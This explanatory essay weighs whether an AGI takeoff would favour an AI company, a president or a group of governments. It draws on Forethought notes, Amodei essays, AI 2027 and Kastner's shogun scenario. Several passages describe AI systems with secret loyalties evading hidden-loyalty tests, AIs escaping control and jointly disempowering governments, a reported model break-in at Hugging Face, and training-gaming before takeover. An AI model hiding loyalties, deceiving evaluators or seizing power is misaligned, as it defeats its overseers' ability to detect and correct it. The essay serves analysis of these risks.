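Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a work-in-progress research note, considers what would happen if an intelligence explosion were so large that the first project to build AGI effectively became the world's government. The project's leaders would decide whom its AI obeyed. That AI might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up.

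The note considers a company less likely to get that far than a single government or a group of governments. The company's own government starts with vastly more military power, can watch what the company is doing, and can take it over by force, or threaten to, once it becomes alarmingly strong.

These advantages help a government only if it notices the danger and acts. A company's prospects therefore depend a lot on how long it is exposed to government intervention. Suppose the government has a 10% chance each month of realising what is happening and stepping in. The chance that it still hasn't done so is 53% after six months and about 8% (0.9^24) after two years. The 10% is invented, and the real figure would rise as the company grew more conspicuous. But the company clearly benefits from moving fast and keeping its progress out of sight for as long as it can.

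A government running its own AI project has no higher authority over it at home, but foreign governments could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips unless it shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model). Forethought thinks such threats would work less well against a group of governments, which would have more military power and could include every country in the chip supply chain.

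### The executive coup

A leader cannot use all of a state's powers alone. A president who wants to jail his opponents or cancel an election needs prosecutors, police and soldiers, any of whom might refuse, stall or talk to a journalist. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too.

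AI that obeys the president could replace people who might refuse his orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. He insists that it put his directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but the resignations may help him because he wanted to replace those officials anyway. The courts, under pressure, let the plan go ahead. Rose Hadshar, a Forethought researcher, told 80,000 Hours that automation could also remove court employees who would have objected, and that AI systems might have no good way to report wrongdoing.

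A president could gain personal control of the army during a crisis. He is already the commander-in-chief, so he has a legitimate reason to want military robots that obey him. Forethought imagines a case in which rushed developers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first, so nobody knows whether they will follow an illegal order until he gives one.

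Even without robots, a president could use cheap AI workers to exercise the many legal powers that governments seldom use because they lack the staff. He could investigate every opponent for offences that prosecutors normally ignore, and each case might be legal. In Forethought's most detailed version of this scenario, his party also wins landslides with AI-written messages. He then launches a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power, claims emergency powers and dissolves the legislature.

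A president seeking unchecked power already commands an army and only needs to change which people or AI systems serve in it, while a company executive would have to build an army or corrupt an existing one. This makes the president's route shorter, though courts, legislatures and regional governments have far more practice at resisting presidents than at resisting AI companies. The president's route also depends on ministries and armies handing their work over to AI. Steckler's examples of old military equipment suggest that armies would be slow to replace soldiers, but AI could take over much sooner from officials who work mainly on documents.

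After the coup, strikes and civil disobedience would have little force against a president whose workers were machines. Forethought adds that he could also replace his own supporters with machines. A general who helped him take power would therefore lose his leverage, because the president would no longer need generals.

Forethought proposes making such a coup harder by spreading out control of autonomous weapons. Different officers could control different groups of weapons, or several officials could have to approve any order to a large group, with a court able to veto it. It also suggests, more tentatively, forbidding these weapons to fire on citizens at home and fitting them with off-switches that do not rely on the AI's own judgement. But armies would have to accept weapons that sometimes refuse an order their commander insists is legal. Commanders would resent this most in wartime, when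 a president would also find it easiest to remove the safeguard.

### The comparison with oil states

After a takeoff, governments could stop relying on taxes on their citizens' work. Oil states give some idea of how governments behave in that position. A ruler who lives on oil revenue mainly needs some engineers to run the wells and enough soldiers to guard them. Governments of resource-rich countries are often less accountable to their citizens, which is part of what social scientists call the resource curse. Forethought argues that AI revenue could likewise leave citizens less able to resist a power grab.

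AI could make rulers less dependent on their people than oil ever did. Oil states still need people to drive lorries, staff ministries and serve in the armed forces, but AI might do all of those jobs.

Oil money alone does not do the damage, however. Norway was a stable democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. An established democracy might likewise keep its institutions intact through a takeoff, and could use the revenue to pay everyone a generous income. But Norway's politicians still depended on Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Nobody knows whether its institutions would have held up as well without that dependence.

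The history of oil also gives some reason to expect governments to gain more than companies. In many of the largest exporting countries, the state eventually took over the oil, and the foreign companies that had developed it became contractors or left. AI may be harder for a state to take over, because a company can copy its models to another country, even though it can't move a data centre any more than an oilfield.

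### Autocracies

An autocrat already has much of the power that an executive coup would bring. If he controls the courts, the police and the press, few people can object when he replaces officials with AI. But he may not have the best AI. Forethought wrote in 2025 that the United States led in AI and that China might lead in future. If progress accelerates, starting a few months behind matters much more.

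Governments can catch up by means other than better research. An autocratic government can order its companies to pool their chips and staff, or have its spies steal an American company's model weights. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) mentions that China might blockade Taiwan, a centre of advanced chipmaking, to slow the United States down. Theft seems to offer the most benefit for the effort, since it could save years of work, but a government that stole last month's model would still need enough chips to run and improve it.

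An autocrat who only wants to stay in power at home doesn't need the most advanced AI. AI that can read everyone's messages and guard the palace is enough, even if American companies have something far better. Autocrats are therefore likely to gain control over their own people from a takeoff, but less likely to gain more than anyone else unless they catch up. They would also have to trust whoever trained the AI. Autocrats have good reason to fear plots among their guards, and an AI guard secretly loyal to someone else would be very hard to detect.

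### Why a government might not act

A government with the power to stop a company might not use it. The previous section gave some reasons to expect delay, and Forethought adds that bureaucracy could slow a government's own AI project and reduce innovation. The president also has to divide his attention between AI and other issues.

Governments depend on companies' expertise too. Today, if a government seized an AI company, many of the researchers could quit, leaving the government with a model it didn't know how to improve. The threat of resignations protects the company less as AI takes over the research. A government could then seize the data centres and carry on without the staff, if the AI obeyed its new owner. But if the company were well ahead, it might be the only organisation that could check its models for secret loyalties, in which case the government would have to rely on the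 people it had just taken the company from.

Companies could also influence the government so that it never tries. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a country in which nobody has a job and candidates compete to offer the most generous state payments. Parties use AI systems from big technology companies to help choose their candidates, and the systems favour politicians who approve of those companies. People grow richer and mostly don't mind, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment.

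She also worries that society will lose track of what is going on, because events move too fast or powerful people deliberately spread confusion. That would remove one of the government's main advantages, since it can't respond to a danger it doesn't understand.

Influence seems the most serious of these weaknesses because it can work slowly and in the open. A company that has won over the government may never face a reaction, while one that relies on delay is safe only until the government reacts. Even the influential company wouldn't necessarily be able to beat a government determined to stop it, and its position would last only as long as it kept politicians on its side.

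### A president and a company together

A head of government and a leading AI company each have something the other needs. The company can supply AI that works for the leader, so he doesn't have to build his own or depend on expertise he can't control. The leader can keep the government from obstructing the company by protecting it from prosecutors and antitrust cases. He can also find it land and electricity and hinder its competitors. If they worked together, fewer people would be able to expose them, since a hostile government would investigate the company and a hostile company might refuse to help the government.

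Such a partnership could develop without anyone conspiring to create it. Forethought expects any AGI project to work closely with the US government, and more closely if there are fewer projects, because officials have limited time to divide among them. The Defense Production Act provides legal ways to bring companies and the government together, through voluntary agreements and a reserve of executives.

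The partners would have trouble trusting each other, though. In a Forethought story set in 2030, the US government puts all frontier AI development into one programme under Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will turn his technology into weapons, so he gives every later system a secret loyalty to himself. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

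A president could betray his partner just as easily, and by simpler means. Once he had AI that he could run and trust, he could have the executive arrested. The alliance is therefore probably strongest while both sides need each other, and becomes dangerous for either side once that side is no longer needed.

### One AGI project or several

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay predicting that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the arrangement to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with its arms manufacturers more than outright nationalisation, and he favoured it. He thought that no start-up could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that none should command superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A democratic government, he argued, at least had a chain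 of command and experience with dangerous weapons.

Six months later, Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concluded that merging the projects would probably do more harm than good, but stressed how uncertain this was. A merger would end the race among Western companies, which might leave more time for safety work. Pooling the companies' chips might also extend the American lead over China enough for the United States to slow down when AI became most dangerous. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a government that had promised voters it would beat China might be politically unable to pause.

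It is just as unclear whether a single project would be more secure. It would give spies fewer places to break into and could use the government's best protection, but it would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come sooner and be more determined. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several companies instead.

Forethought is more confident that a merger would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell good AI to the public, while a monopoly can keep its best systems for itself. Competitors also employ people who know how to find a secret loyalty in a rival's AI and would want to expose it. A single project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and the law could forbid it to lobby or invest in the media. But Forethought asks what would make such a powerful project follow these rules.

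Much of the disagreement depends on whether dictatorship or a catastrophe from misaligned AI seems more likely. Forethought puts the chance of a misalignment catastrophe below 10%, but acknowledges that many people put it higher. Someone with a higher estimate could reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship in return for a slower, more careful project, if a merger did slow development.

More than one AGI project could remain viable even as costs rise. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to develop, two projects could split the revenue equally and both make a profit. Antitrust law discourages monopolies, and the government can get much of what it wants through contracts. To keep one company from getting too far ahead, regulators could require it to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model.

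*AGI and World Government*, published in January 2026, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that the first AGI project could become a world government, which is a reason to want governments in charge of it. A private project would by default make its AI obey the chief executive or the company's owners. Governments that expect to intervene eventually would also do better to prepare than to take over a company in a panic.

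However, the note describes a project shared by several democracies rather than a monopoly held by one government. If one member turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. Members would agree to renegotiate the arrangement after a set number of years, and each would have a fixed share of the votes so that no country could gain influence by increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. This addresses the 2024 worry about power better than a purely American project would, but the United States would have to share control that it might be able to keep for itself. The note is part of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), most of which comes from a line of research that the organisation does not currently plan to continue.

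### Shares instead of nationalisation

By early December 2026, the United States had not nationalised a frontier AI company, but politicians had become much more interested in the government owning part of one. On 5 June President Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, a few days after Senator Bernie Sanders made a similar case (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In July BNN Bloomberg relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company (2026, *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake*). Altman was reportedly suggesting that other leading AI companies do the same (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

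A government that owned 5% of a company would have a financial interest in the success of a business it was supposed to regulate, though it would not control the company. The sums would be much smaller than an oil state's revenues. If the company were worth a trillion dollars, the entire stake would be worth $50 billion, or about 1% of what the federal government collects in a year.

A Senate defence panel proposed restricting the Pentagon's stakes in private companies and adding an oversight board and briefings (Williams, 2026, *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon's use of ownership stakes in private companies*). In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes government control altogether and notes that people have called for it in every major technological revolution. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need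 to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that oligarchs shouldn't be allowed to keep it. Of these positions, Ackerman's would limit the companies most, but it would also be the most useful to a president who wanted to escape the limits of his office.

A bipartisan bill from July would give the government a narrower power. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". The sponsors cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. A president could abuse this power by threatening companies that displeased him, but he could not use it to take their AI for himself.

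## Whether rule by an executive would be as bad as authoritarian rule

The way companies behave now is a poor guide to what an executive would do once nobody could stop him. Most people would rather be at the mercy of a company than of a dictator, and today they have good reason, because the worst thing a software company normally does to someone is close an account. But companies are mild partly because governments can punish them.

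The argument that he would be as bad as an authoritarian head of state goes like this:

1. How badly a ruler treats people depends on what the ruler wants and what restrains him, not on his title.
2. Advanced AI removes the restraints on executives and heads of state alike.
3. Business doesn't bring kinder people to the top than politics does.
4. Therefore an executive with unchecked power would, on average, be about as bad as a head of state with unchecked power.

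This is a claim about averages, so a particular executive could still be far better than a particular dictator. It also depends on AI removing the restraints completely. If AI only weakened them, the ruler who started with more restraints would probably still be milder.

Today's autocracies are also a poor guide to how bad either kind of rule could be. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that there is a limit to how cruel the people who carry out an autocrat's orders are willing to be. If AI replaced those people, an executive and an authoritarian ruler could both be worse than any autocrat now alive.

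### Running a country like a company

A leader's title matters a great deal today because it comes with restraints. A president faces elections and courts, and a chief executive answers to a board and regulators. Without those restraints, a ruler's former job might still matter if it had shaped what they want. A longtime business executive may want wealth and admiration, while a longtime ruling-party official may want everyone to accept the party's doctrine. Competence matters too, since a well-meaning ruler who wrecks the economy can do enormous harm.

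Curtis Yarvin, a software developer and political writer, thinks that countries would be better off under something like a chief executive. The journalist Bethany McLean and the economist Luigi Zingales describe his ideas in the Chicago Booth Review podcast *Is Silicon Valley Turning Fascist?* (2025). Yarvin would replace American democracy with what he calls a monarchy, run by a CEO, and break countries into small territories controlled by technology companies. Anyone who disliked one ruler could move to another's territory. In 2012 he proposed a plan called RAGE, short for "Retire All Government Employees".

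Zingales objects that companies treat customers well because they have competitors. Someone who doesn't like Tesla can buy a Mercedes, but moving to another country is much harder. He adds that a company is itself a small planned economy, so people who admire free markets shouldn't want to run a whole country like one. Governments also do harder work, because it is easier to maximise profit than to give money away well. Yarvin claims that an average CEO would govern better than the politicians. Zingales replies that his native Italy elected an excellent entrepreneur, Silvio Berlusconi, who in his view ran the country terribly.

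Berlusconi is only one example, and he had to deal with a parliament, courts and voters, so he never had the powers that Yarvin wants a ruler to have. Zingales also accepts that trying out different rules in one city can work. China did this in Shenzhen, imitating Hong Kong, before extending the changes to the rest of the country. But China's national government could have ended the Shenzhen experiment.

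AI would weaken the one protection Yarvin offers residents, the threat to leave. That threat restrains a ruler only if he loses something when people go. McLean doubted that such cities would last if the rich couldn't find anyone to clean their houses and look after their children. If robots did that work and AI did the rest, a ruler might be glad to see people leave.

### Customers, staff and investors

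The best reason to expect an executive to rule mildly is that companies need people's voluntary cooperation. They need customers to buy, staff to stay and investors to keep putting in money. A company that terrorised people would soon run short of all three, at least while they had somewhere else to go.

AI could end these needs, though probably not all at once. The company might stop needing staff first, since an intelligence explosion involves replacing researchers and engineers. Investors matter until profits can pay for the company's expansion, but they mostly want a return and will object to cruelty only if it costs them money. Customers would probably matter longest, but if AI did most of the paid work, many people would have little to spend. A company that owned mines, factories, robots and power stations could also make whatever its owners wanted without selling anything.

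A company would therefore have strong reasons to be pleasant while it was growing, but these could disappear once it had won. Heads of state would lose the same reasons once they no longer needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

An executive still has a government above him until he captures or defeats it. The claim that AI removes the restraints on both rulers is therefore plausible for a complete takeover but exaggerated for a partial one.

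### The sort of person who would seize power

Psychologists have tried to measure psychopathic traits in managers and politicians, but even a clear difference between the two groups might matter less than expected, partly because luck plays a large role in who leads an AI company. Fortune quotes Amodei as saying there is "a certain randomness to how a few people end up leading these companies".

A more important reason is that the average executive isn't the one to worry about. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), the researcher Tom Davidson argues that we should compare those who would actually seize power, and illustrates this with bell curves and a cutoff.

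To illustrate the effect of a cutoff with invented numbers, suppose we could score people's character on a scale where heads of government average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and anyone below −1 would seize power if given the chance. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average score of those below a cutoff c is μ − σ × φ(z)/Φ(z), where z is (c − μ)/σ, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z.

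| Group | Average | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Average score of that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| Chief executives | 0.2 | 1 | 12% | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | 3 | 25% | −2.8 |

The chief executives here are slightly kinder on average than the heads of government, so fewer of them would seize power. But those who would are almost exactly as bad as the heads of government who would. The conclusion about unchecked rulers could therefore hold even if businesses promoted somewhat kinder people.

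Heads of government might need less ruthlessness to take power, because they already command an army. If the cutoff for them were −0.5, 31% would take power, and their average score would be −1.1. On these numbers, presidents would become dictators more often than executives, but those who did would be less extreme on average. An executive who gained control gradually, without having to break a law or betray a colleague, wouldn't have been selected for ruthlessness in this way.

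### Davidson's comparison with an AI takeover

In a rough note published for feedback, Davidson goes further and suggests that a human dictator might be worse than an AI system that took over on its own. He reasons that developers train AI systems to be helpful and honest and can monitor them closely, whereas evolution and ordinary life have often rewarded people for selfishness. He therefore expects AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

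If an AI system seized power, that would show its training had gone badly wrong, so the AI systems in the table rank worst despite their high average. But Davidson doubts that the cutoff is that simple, because whether someone seizes power depends more on respect for law and other people's freedom than on good long-term goals. Training might fail to make an AI system accept human control but still give it fairly decent values.

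A person who seized power would probably score high on narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy, and could be vengeful or sadistic in ways that Davidson thinks less likely for an AI system. But he also says that a dictator who felt secure would have less practical reason to hurt people, and that future AI systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and might use the world for something people would find worthless. He still leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad.

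Many readers disagreed with *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* when it appeared on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Several said its argument holds only if alignment is easy. In their view, a capable AI system with almost any goal would behave well in training, because good behaviour earns rewards until the system has a chance to take over. That behaviour would then be poor evidence of its goals.

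Another objection was that almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct. Most of what people want, including love, fear and admiration, they want from other people, whereas an AI system might have no use for people. One participant answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them, and that if Hitler could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred, he might have killed more than 95% of humanity. The reply was that even a few survivors could someday improve their situation, which would be impossible after extinction.

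The objection about extinction seems the strongest, because it doesn't require the AI system to be malicious. It also gives some reason to prefer any human ruler, corporate or political, to a misaligned AI. But Davidson's argument weakens the case for handing control to a single careful company or government just to avoid an AI takeover, since the controller could be nearly as dangerous.

### How a company could be worse

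Even brutal states usually claim to act for their people. Dissidents can hold them to that claim, and soldiers may remember it when they are ordered to shoot. A company has duties to its owners and contracts with its customers, but it owes very little to anyone else. If a company came to rule a country, the people living there would have no right to vote it out. Its board would have a procedure for choosing a new chief executive, but that procedure was not designed for choosing who governs a country.

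In 2016, Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning to let people across much of the world elect representatives to a new governance board, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Truthdig reports that the company never did so, and that its board now consists mostly of current and former executives, along with a retired general and a computer scientist.

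Truthdig calls it tyranny for companies to build superintelligence without asking the public. That uses the word too loosely, since companies routinely launch products without a vote and legislatures can ban those products. The complaint is stronger when the makers say their product might kill everyone, and when the product could leave legislatures unable to ban anything.

Companies can also keep more secrets than democratic governments. Citizens can use freedom-of-information laws to obtain many official documents, but they can't demand a company's internal emails. This openness is an advantage of democracies in particular, because authoritarian governments publish little that might embarrass them.

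The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025), a report opposing the power of large technology companies, argues that whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society matters more than whether ChatGPT is useful. In its view, AI is mostly used on people rather than by them, and they often can't see the systems that judge them, understand the decisions or get anyone to correct a mistake. But its clearest example of coercion is immigration enforcement, where a government uses the AI. That is stronger evidence against companies and states working together than against companies alone.

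### How a state could be worse

A government that turns on its people already has prisons, informers and an army, so repression could start sooner and reach further than under an executive. Amodei imagines AI that reads everyone's messages and lists those who disagree with the government, including people who have never openly said so. He also fears propaganda from an AI companion that gets to know someone over years and gradually changes their opinions.

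States are also more likely to have an official ideology. A company that wants money can ignore what its customers believe as long as they pay, but the totalitarian states of the last century punished people who threatened nobody's income. However, Truthdig argues that some AI executives have an ideology too, a hope that technology will let people outgrow their biology. A ruler who no longer needed money might care more about such ideas.

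Rivalry with other states gives rulers another reason to be harsh. Fear of foreign enemies helps them justify surveillance, conscription and secret trials. Companies don't expect military attacks from their rivals, but an executive who took over a country would inherit its foreign enemies.

These differences make a state look worse at first, but they would shrink if the executive held power for long, since he could build prisons, adopt a doctrine and find enemies of his own.

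### Amodei's case for arming democracies

Amodei lists four kinds of actor that might use AI to seize power, in descending order of how much they worry him: China's ruling party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. The companies have data centres, expertise and daily contact with as many as hundreds of millions of people, whom they could try to brainwash. They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. Much of what they would need to do to build an AI autocracy would be illegal, or at least very suspicious.

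Amodei ranks the actors by access to AI, existing political power and history of repression. These are good reasons to think one actor is more likely than another to take power, but they don't show how an executive would treat people after taking it. So the ranking could be right and an executive could still be as bad as a dictator. Amodei also runs an AI company, which gives him an interest in where companies rank, though he could have left them out.

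Amodei wants democracies to have stronger AI than autocracies because he sees no other way to stop the autocracies. He would deny China advanced chips, which might give democracies a few years to develop AI more carefully. But he compares democratic governments to an immune system that can turn on the body, and he thinks they should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He also worries that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

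In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He cites the East India Company as a warning about companies that take on state powers. His proposed limits on autonomous weapons closely resemble Forethought's. He also proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action have a right to AI at least as capable as the government's. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than ordinary businesses do, and gives the example of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

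Critics of Anthropic's CEO mostly object to his position in the AI race. The Decoder reports that some accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* faults him for treating the commercial race as inevitable when leaders like him choose to take part in it. Truthdig objects that he promises a renaissance of democracy after superintelligence arrives but doesn't let people vote on whether to build it.

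A bigger problem for his plan is the risk of an executive coup, which could remove the restraints that make democracies safer than autocracies. His limits on domestic use might not survive a coup, and they wouldn't protect people in other countries, who can't vote in American elections. But if an autocracy would otherwise take the lead, a democracy with weak limits may still be the less risky option.

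### Rule by platforms

Large platforms could come to control much of people's lives without anyone in charge who resembles a tyrant. Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, argues in his book *Technofeudalism* (2023) that this has already happened. In his view, sites like Amazon look like markets but are closer to feudal estates, whose owners charge other businesses "cloud rent" for access to customers. He says traditional manufacturers still make profits but have become the platforms' vassals.

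In Wired's *Welcome to the age of technofeudalism* (2024), Varoufakis calls ordinary users "cloud serfs" because anyone who uploads a video to TikTok or Instagram adds to the company's capital for free. He calls the platforms' networked algorithms "cloud capital" because, unlike a steam engine, they mainly serve to change people's behaviour. In *Palantir and the New Order* (2026), he adds that the owners of this capital now need an ideology, which he calls "techlordism", to justify their rule.

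Green Left's *Technofeudalism* objects to calling today's economy feudal, because technology companies are still only a small part of it and people spend much of their money on housing, food and transport. This is a good objection, but it would be much weaker after a takeoff in which AI companies supplied most of the economy's labour. "Serf" still seems too strong, because a lord could hunt down a runaway serf and TikTok can't do that to someone who deletes the app.

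Platform rule would probably harm more people than a tyrant would, but less severely. People might pay too much, lose an account with nobody to appeal to, or spend their evenings on whatever an algorithm ranked as most profitable. Each platform usually controls only part of someone's life, and it has little reason to imprison or kill anyone.

The difference between rule by an executive and authoritarian rule would narrow if people relied on AI for most of what they knew. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that people's beliefs might then depend almost entirely on which AI systems they used most. A company could influence an election by shaping those beliefs, without giving anyone orders. Competition between platforms would help if their AI systems gave people different views, but not if they all favoured the same policies on AI.

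### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose control even if no executive or politician tried to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because the institutions need them. If AI ended that need, votes and purchases would also have less effect.

This could happen through many decisions that look sensible at the time. A company might let AI choose its suppliers because AI does it better, and a ministry might let AI draft its rules because rival countries already do. Culture could change once AI produced most of what people read and watched. Kulveit and colleagues expect changes in one area to reinforce those in others. For example, a company that profited from automation could lobby for laws that allowed more of it. The owners of AI companies might gain at first, but they too could lose influence if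 they let AI make their decisions.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts leave out politics. They include feedback that makes the problem worse but almost none that would slow it down. He expects people who foresee losing their jobs or their say in government to organise, vote, strike and perhaps riot. He therefore thinks serious conflict is likely before AI systems are capable enough to make people unnecessary, rather than a slow slide without opposition.

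That objection is convincing for the early stages, when strikes still hurt employers and governments still need taxpayers, but less so later, because resistance depends on the leverage that people would be losing. Conflict could also speed up that loss if a frightened government used AI to control the protests. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing tokens (the pieces of text that AI models process), argues that countries must pass such a tax before AI revenue lets governments ignore what citizens want.

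Asking whether an executive is kinder than a president doesn't help much, because a country's companies and government could both have decent leaders and still end up with no need to listen to citizens.

### Why lock-in raises the stakes

Bad rulers have always lost power eventually, because they died, their armies changed sides, their economies failed or their neighbours invaded. AI could make each of these less likely to end a regime. Machines wouldn't mutiny, and they could keep enforcing a ruler's instructions after his death. Rivalry between several dictatorships might not end them either. Amodei points out that each could remain secure against its own unarmed population while none could conquer the others.

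Once a regime can last that long, its durability can matter more than its cruelty. Suppose one ruler does 10 units of harm a year and has a 5% chance each year of losing power. On average, he will last 20 years and do 200 units of harm. A milder ruler who does 1 unit a year and has a 0.1% chance each year of losing power will last 1,000 years on average and do 1,000 units. These numbers are invented too, but they show why a gentle corporate ruler could be worse in the long run than a vicious dictator. Gentleness might even help him last, because fewer people would want to overthrow him.

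People can suffer from lock-in without being poor or frightened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which humans are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. People delegate decisions all the time and can take the authority back. Delegating to AI causes a permanent loss of influence when they have no realistic way to do so, even if voters and parliaments keep their formal powers.

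Even a well-meaning ruler could do lasting harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* asks readers to imagine AI systems trained in the 1960s, when many people saw nothing wrong with prejudices that now seem appalling. A kind ruler from that time could have preserved those prejudices for centuries while believing he was doing right. Today's executives and presidents presumably have moral blind spots too, as do the people who would choose between them.

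## Scenarios, wargames and probability estimates

AI has never made a company or a government all-powerful, so there is no past record to show which is likelier. People have instead written detailed scenarios, run wargames and estimated probabilities from intuition. Scenarios and wargames are good for finding moves that nobody had thought of, but poor at showing how likely those moves are. The probability estimates look more precise, but the main ones come from a small circle of people.

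### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, rather than single out a real one. OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. Its AI takes over more and more of the research, an intelligence explosion follows, and the story splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending, the American and Chinese AI systems escape all human control and cooperate to disempower both countries' governments, a danger Cotra also takes seriously. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain discovers that its most capable model is misaligned and shuts it down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain the rival projects' computing power. A joint committee of government and company representatives ends up controlling the AI, and the chief executive is only one of several people with a say.

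So neither a company nor a government wins alone. The president's move also has a weaker legal basis than the story suggests, because the Act no longer lets a president requisition property.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is the happier one, but AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, does not think it is good. The group later called so much power in one committee "less-than-desirable". Its July 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040*, summed up the earlier scenario as a prediction of "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power".

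The committee is weak evidence about who would gain most from a takeoff. Kokotajlo and his co-writers aimed for accuracy, and wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They wrote the race ending first. They added the ending with the committee because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, which doesn't mean they thought it likely.

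Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has a good record as a forecaster. In a 2021 scenario, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, he predicted $100 million training runs and sweeping export controls on AI chips, though he also got many things wrong. Those forecasts were about technology and trade policy, so they don't show that he can predict who would win a political struggle. He and his colleagues call that task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They later clarified that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

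### The executive behind the president

In October 2025, the AI Futures Project published a scenario by Alex Kastner in which a chief executive quietly takes over the world. It starts from the same story as *AI 2027*, but OpenBrain's chief executive acts before the government does.

In one scenario, the chief executive of an AI company expects by July 2027 that officials will soon realise how important AI is. He fears that they will nationalise his company, regulate it out of existence or misuse its AI. He wants a wonderful future for humanity but also likes being in charge, so he easily persuades himself that the government mustn't push him aside. In August the company's internal oversight fails, and he secretly makes its AI loyal to him.

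The government then responds roughly as it should. The president sets up an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, which decides by vote, and the chief executive loses his special access. Some members consider taking more power for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it. In early 2028 the president merges the rival American projects into OpenBrain's, officially as something like equal partners. The other chief executives don't trust OpenBrain's chief executive and insist on testing his AI for hidden loyalties. They find nothing, because the AI is much more capable than the systems testing it, and officials attribute their complaints to envy.

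After that he can take his time. As AI spreads through the economy, the government and the armed forces, it improves his reputation and hinders his opponents. A politician close to him wins the presidential election in November 2028 and makes him a special adviser, and he gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. When China wants to divide Earth and space into spheres of influence, its diplomats settle the matter with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands. He could probably stage a coup, but he has no reason to. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who held the real power in Japan while the emperor kept the title.

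Life under this man is fairly pleasant. There is peace, and people enjoy new medicines and consumer goods. The AI Futures Project warns that such a dictatorship could go much worse, with brainwashing, a police state or even genocide.

In both Kastner's story and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the government steps in and a committee takes charge. The committee holds real power in *AI 2027*, but in Kastner's story it only believes it does, because the chief executive had already secretly gained control of the AI. The government can make little use of its army and courts against him because it doesn't know he is an enemy. The merger even helps him, because it removes the competitors most likely to expose him. Forethought made this point in 2024 when it argued against a single Western AGI project.

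### Kastner's four assumptions

Kastner's scenario makes four assumptions: alignment works, nobody can confidently check whether it has worked, one company has a commanding lead, and so does one country. The company, OpenBrain, is three to six months ahead of its American rivals. That is not very different from the gaps between today's leading companies, so its lead is commanding only because progress is so fast.

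The last assumption is that the chief executive of a major AI company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity to gain it. AI Futures Project leaves readers to decide how dubious that is.

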